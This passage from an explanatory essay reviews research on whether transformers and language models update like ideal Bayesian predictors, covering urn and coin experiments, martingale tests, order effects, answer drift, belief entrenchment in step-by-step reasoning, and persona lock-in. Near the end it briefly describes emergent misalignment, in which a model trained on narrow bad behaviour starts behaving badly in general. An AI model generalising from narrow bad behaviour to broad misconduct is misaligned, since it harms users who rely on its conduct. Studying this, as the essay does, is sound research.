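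Their simplest transformer learned from sequences of coin tosses. For each sequence, they drew the coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and tossed the coin 511 times. The ideal predictor for such data is the original Pólya's urn, so the final share of ones should be uniformly distributed across many long runs. They generated 1,000 runs of 450 tosses from an empty prompt, and the shares closely followed the uniform distribution. They then generated runs from a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 ones, for which the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The shares in these runs also closely followed the posterior.

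The paper shows this agreement in histograms and gives no measure of distance. With 1,000 runs, each tenth of the range should contain about 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so the test would detect a badly wrong prior but not a slightly wrong one.

Comparing finished runs can show differences between predictors that a single forecast doesn't. A predictor whose prior is entirely on a fair coin and one with a uniform prior over the coin's bias both give the first toss a 50% chance of being a one. But after 450 tosses, about 97% of the first predictor's runs have between 45% and 55% ones, compared with 10% of the second's.

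Baker and colleagues did a similar check with 5,000 runs of 2,000 symbols each. They tested one transformer trained on coin tosses and another trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They compared the recovered priors with the exact ones. They also put the exact Bayesian predictor through the same procedure to see how much error came from sampling alone. They treat the results as validating the method.

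### A short list of sources

In three further experiments, Aswadi and colleagues generated each training sequence from a source chosen with equal probability from a fixed list. This is much closer to a predictor with a few personas than the coin is, because a coin can have any bias, so its runs never settle on one item from a list.

| Hidden source | Sources on the list | Runs from an empty prompt | Length of each run |
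|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with balls of 12 colours | 8 | 1,024 | 255 draws |
| Linear rule with 8 coefficients | 8 | 3,000 | 56 examples |
| Markov chain with 10 symbols | 4 | 1,024 | 400 symbols |

The urns here have fixed contents, unlike Pólya's. A linear rule multiplies eight input numbers by hidden coefficients, then adds up the results and some random noise. In a Markov chain, the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next one.

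With eight urns on the list, an ideal predictor would settle on each urn in about 128 of the 1,024 runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6. The runs are long enough for it to settle, because two urns generated by the experimenters' method differ on average by 11/12 of a nat per draw. Even a fairly similar pair should be distinguishable long before the 255th draw.

The recovered prior matched the training list in all three experiments. The paper shows this in graphs of quantities such as the share of each colour, but doesn't give the number of runs that ended on each urn. A large imbalance would still be visible in the graphs, because in long runs the share of any one colour should cluster around eight values, one for each urn, with an eighth of the runs at each. Among these studies, this comes closest to directly testing whether a trained transformer settles on each source as often as its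 prior weight implies.

The transformers also updated about correctly on evidence. After a short prompt from a listed source (16 draws for the urns, 8 examples or symbols for the others), the recovered posteriors matched the exact ones, though less closely for the Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the Markov chain network was too small, since it had to track 90 free probabilities with about as many parameters as the urn network used for 11. The mismatch may also be partly due to their exact posterior, which ignored the evidence in a prompt's first symbol.

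### Where the small transformers depart from the ideal

The clearest mismatch came when the experimenters gave the regression transformer eight examples of a linear rule that was not on the list. Its runs matched neither the posterior over the eight listed rules nor the posterior over all possible rules. The runs may reflect some other distribution over rules, or no consistent distribution at all. Aswadi and colleagues say they can't tell which.

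The prior that the transformers appeared to use depended on how long the list of sources was and how long the networks had trained. The experimenters trained separate networks on lists of up to 65,536 linear rules, 4,096 urns or 2,048 Markov chains. As the lists grew, the networks behaved more and more as though any source of the same kind were possible, although a predictor that considered only the listed sources would have had a lower log loss. With 32 urns or linear rules, or 8 Markov chains, the networks behaved this way early in training and only later specialised in the sources on the list.

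A network whose prior is too broad can still keep the expected weight on each source constant, but its runs will settle on sources that never produced any training text. By analogy, a language model trained on millions of writers might settle on a writer who never existed.

Sequence length can also affect how accurately a transformer updates. Ye and Namkoong compared transformers' posteriors for a linear rule with the exact posterior. The best design they tested was built for data whose order doesn't matter. When trained on sequences of two examples, its posterior differed from the exact one by 7 to 13 nats, depending on the size of the problem. When it was trained on sequences of 128 examples, the gap was 0.02 to 0.19 nats. A standard GPT-2 design did poorly on longer sequences but improved when they removed the part that encodes each item's position. A long self-generated run may therefore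 take a network beyond the lengths at which it learned to update correctly.

TabPFN, a larger transformer of the same general kind, makes predictions from small tables of real data. Aswadi and colleagues review the attempts to test it. Nagler and Rügamer found that it fails the martingale property, and used it only for the first step of their simulations. Ng and colleagues found that it departs even from a weaker condition that only requires the drift to die away, but its ranges for unknown quantities still contained the true values about as often as they should. A third group tested whether the total drift is finite but couldn't reach a conclusion, because the test needs an enormous number of simulated runs.

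### Coin flips and patients in language models

In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested whether language models' forecasts form a martingale on data whose order doesn't matter, which can be done without knowing a model's prior. They put a series of observations in the prompt, had the model continue it many times, and checked whether later items had the same average across these continuations as the first one. They also checked whether each generated item was as strongly related to distant items as to the next one, as it would be in Pólya's urn.

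The experiments used three kinds of invented data: coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts about patients. Half the patients had a symptom, and 70% of those had a disease, compared with 30% of the others. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. For comparison, an ordinary Bayesian model generated continuations of the same data to show the range of results to expect by chance.

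| Data | Items in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, except for GPT-4 |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normal numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients | 80 | 40 | Violations in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian forecasts when the experimenters changed the settings of the normal-number test. On coin tosses, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain why the newer models did worse.

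A third check measured the spread of results across runs, which should shrink as a model sees more real tosses before it starts generating. The spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that these models learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way. Their evidence is strong for the forecasts they tested, but it is weaker evidence against a hidden mixture. Suppose an ideal predictor gives a weight of 0.8 to a source that always produces ones 30% of the time, and 0.2 to a source that does so for 60 tosses and then switches to 50%. Its forecast rises from 30% for the 51st toss to 34% for the 100th, so it would fail the test even though its weights are a martingale.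 Text from the internet contains many series that change partway through, so a language model might reasonably give such sources some weight. Still, a model that does so is unsuitable for a clinical trial, where the design guarantees that the order of the patients doesn't matter.

Occasional mistakes also matter more in longer runs. If a model has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake at each item, it will make at least one in 12% of runs of 25 items and 39% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they kept the runs short and removed outliers.

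### What order effects cost

A model that fails these checks must give some data a different probability when the data is reordered. This fault may be small if measured by the added log loss, as Chlon and colleagues propose.

The previous section's predictor, which counts the first message fully and the second by half, shows how to measure it. After a polite message and then a rude one, the predictor gives the next message a 74% chance of being polite. After the same messages in the opposite order, it gives 58%. The correct forecast is 63% in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct forecast is 0.028 nats in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The two orders are equally likely, so the average divergence is 0.017 nats.

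If the predictor averaged its forecasts for both orders, the result would be 66%, with only 0.002 nats of extra loss. Nearly all of the predictor's extra loss therefore comes from its dependence on order. Averaging forecasts never raises the expected loss, because −log q is a convex function of q. So a model's forecasts can depend heavily on order while their average over all orders is close to Bayesian.

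This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a single order effect refutes the Bayesian account. For long runs of self-conditioning, though, the total cost matters. If a model's log loss over a whole run is D nats above the ideal on average, then the probability that the run settles on a given persona can differ from the ideal by at most

√(D/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality, which *From Drift to Coherence* also uses in its proofs. A total excess of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. An excess of 0.0001 nats per message adds up to 0.1 nats over 1,000 messages, which allows an error of up to 22 points. The true error may be much smaller.

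### The same question a hundred times

*From Drift to Coherence* runs the test on quiz questions instead of invented data. The language model answered each question repeatedly in a single list, so its earlier answers stayed in its context. In the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, the list had 100 lines. Because each question has only four or five possible answers, the paper could record the model's exact probability for each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

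The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, both post-trained to follow instructions. The experimenters measured drift on 50 questions from three quiz sets, and accuracy on 200 questions each from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge and 100 from TinyMMLU.

In the example they present, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. If the probabilities were a martingale, the average would not have moved. The drift was much smaller when the experimenters began the list with five "seed answers", each collected by asking the model the question separately. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1 benefited similarly from seeding.

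A steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. Suppose the probability of answer A always rises by 10 points after a list that begins with A and falls by 10 points after an equally common list that begins with B. The average stays the same, but anyone who has read the list can predict the change. The paper therefore also compares the model's next forecast with its expected later forecasts after particular lists of answers, and graphs the distances between them. For practical reasons, the experimenters sampled only from the five most likely lists at each length tested.

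The accuracy figures give a better idea of how much a self-generated list can change the outcome. For Llama, they compare the direct answer with the answer favoured by the long lists:

| | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| List without seed answers | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| List with one seed answer | 74.0% | 77.8% | 59.2% |
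| List with five seed answers | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |

Without seed answers, Llama was 28 percentage points less accurate on CommonsenseQA when prompted for a list than when asked directly. The drop can't all be attributed to drift, because the list prompt is long and complicated while the direct prompt is simple. But even after its answers settled down, the model evidently didn't return to the answer it gives when asked directly.

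The paper compares the early drift to the "burn-in" of some statistical simulations, where researchers discard the first results because the effect of the starting point fades. But an early drift in the odds between personas would have a permanent effect. If the steady persona's expected weight fell from 0.70 to 0.60 over the first five messages and stayed constant after that, 60% of runs would settle on the steady persona instead of 70%, however long they continued.

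The experiment also differs from ordinary self-conditioning because its prompts told the models to make each answer an independent draw and ignore earlier answers. An ideal model that obeyed would keep the same probabilities throughout the list and never lock in to one answer. The drift therefore partly measures how well the models follow this unusual instruction.

Fine-tuning both models to make their early forecasts match their later ones reduced the drift on all three sets of questions, although the training questions came only from CommonsenseQA. It didn't reliably bring the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 11 percentage points for direct answers, 20 for lists with five seed answers, and 7 when the experimenters combined seed answers with fine-tuning.

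In a preliminary extension, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model answered 50 questions from a mathematics test and 50 from a graduate-level science test, writing out its reasoning before each answer. The experimenters tracked a numerical summary of the reasoning's content, which also changed most at the beginning and became more consistent later.

### Beliefs that reinforce themselves

People often worry that a model which reasons at length will talk itself into whatever it already believes. To measure this, the researchers behind *Martingale Score* fitted a straight line:

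change in belief = β₀ + β₁ · (belief before the change).

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for an ideal Bayesian. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment.

Entrenchment shifts the average belief, whereas lock-in leaves it where it started. With entrenchment, a belief of 0.7 might rise to 0.75 on average, which changes how often each persona wins.

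The study tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and judged whether a conference should accept a research paper. They did this under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to think critically, and instructions to stick to their existing view. Each combination involved more than 100 questions.

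When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The three exceptions all came from paper reviews under the instruction to stick to the existing view. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, a belief of 0.9 rises by about 0.08 more per reasoning step than a belief of 0.1. At 0.037, the difference is only 0.03, but if the same slope applied at every step, a gap of 0.20 between two beliefs would widen to 0.29 after ten steps.

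Entrenchment was weaker when two copies of a model debated the question instead. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall.

These scores depend on how the researchers measured belief. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated how likely the proposition was to be true. Its ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators (0.88 and 0.72), who rated about 20 problems each. Random errors in the ratings would tend to lower the scores, because a belief that GPT-4o rated too high would usually seem to fall at the next step. But systematic errors could raise them. If GPT-4o underestimated how reliably a model's opening remarks predict its conclusion, its ratings would keep moving in the direction they already leaned.

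Low sampling temperature is another possible cause, because it can make even an ideal predictor's weights drift. The researchers ran most of the models at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, the ideal predictor in the messaging example, with starting weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the steady persona, would score 0.11 based on its average changes after one message. That is higher than any of the three averages above. However, the researchers ran Gemini at a temperature of 1, and all nine of its step-by-step scores were still positive, eight of them significantly. So low temperature probably doesn't explain the whole result.

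Models with higher entrenchment scores tended to make worse forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. According to the fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a model with no entrenchment would have a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a model with an entrenchment score of 0.04 would have one above it. The researchers did not establish the same relationship for paper reviews.

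### Counting personas

None of these studies counted how often a language model's runs settle on each persona. Falck and colleagues tracked generated data, *From Drift to Coherence* tracked the probabilities of quiz answers, and *Martingale Score* tracked another model's ratings of an argument. A model could fail all three tests while keeping the odds between two writing styles roughly constant, or pass all three and drift towards one style over a long conversation. The models tested were also either small or well behind today's best.

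Some evidence suggests that chat models infer a persona from context. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* found that a model's surprise at text written in a role falls over several dozen tokens. In that experiment, the model read text in a known role. The experiment didn't start the model uncertain between several roles, let it write, and count how many runs ended in each.

Aswadi and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer, but they haven't run it. They would train a small transformer on a mixture of personas and use predictive Monte Carlo to follow its posterior before, during and after it sees examples of bad behaviour. They are interested in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

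A first version could use the steady and surly personas. Researchers would train a transformer on conversations, 70% of them written by the steady persona. They would then have it generate 1,000 runs of 40 messages from an empty prompt, and count the polite messages in each run. About 700 runs should settle on the steady persona. Chance would be very unlikely to produce 750.

The same count would be less informative for a large language model, because nobody knows what number to expect. Researchers can't test for Bayesian updating by stopping a run partway, generating many continuations, and counting how many end with each persona. The odds estimated this way stay constant on average for any model that samples from its own unaltered probabilities, even an untrained one. A useful test needs a separate estimate of the personas' weights. Researchers could get one from the model's forecast for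 its first message, but only if they had first established each persona's habits.
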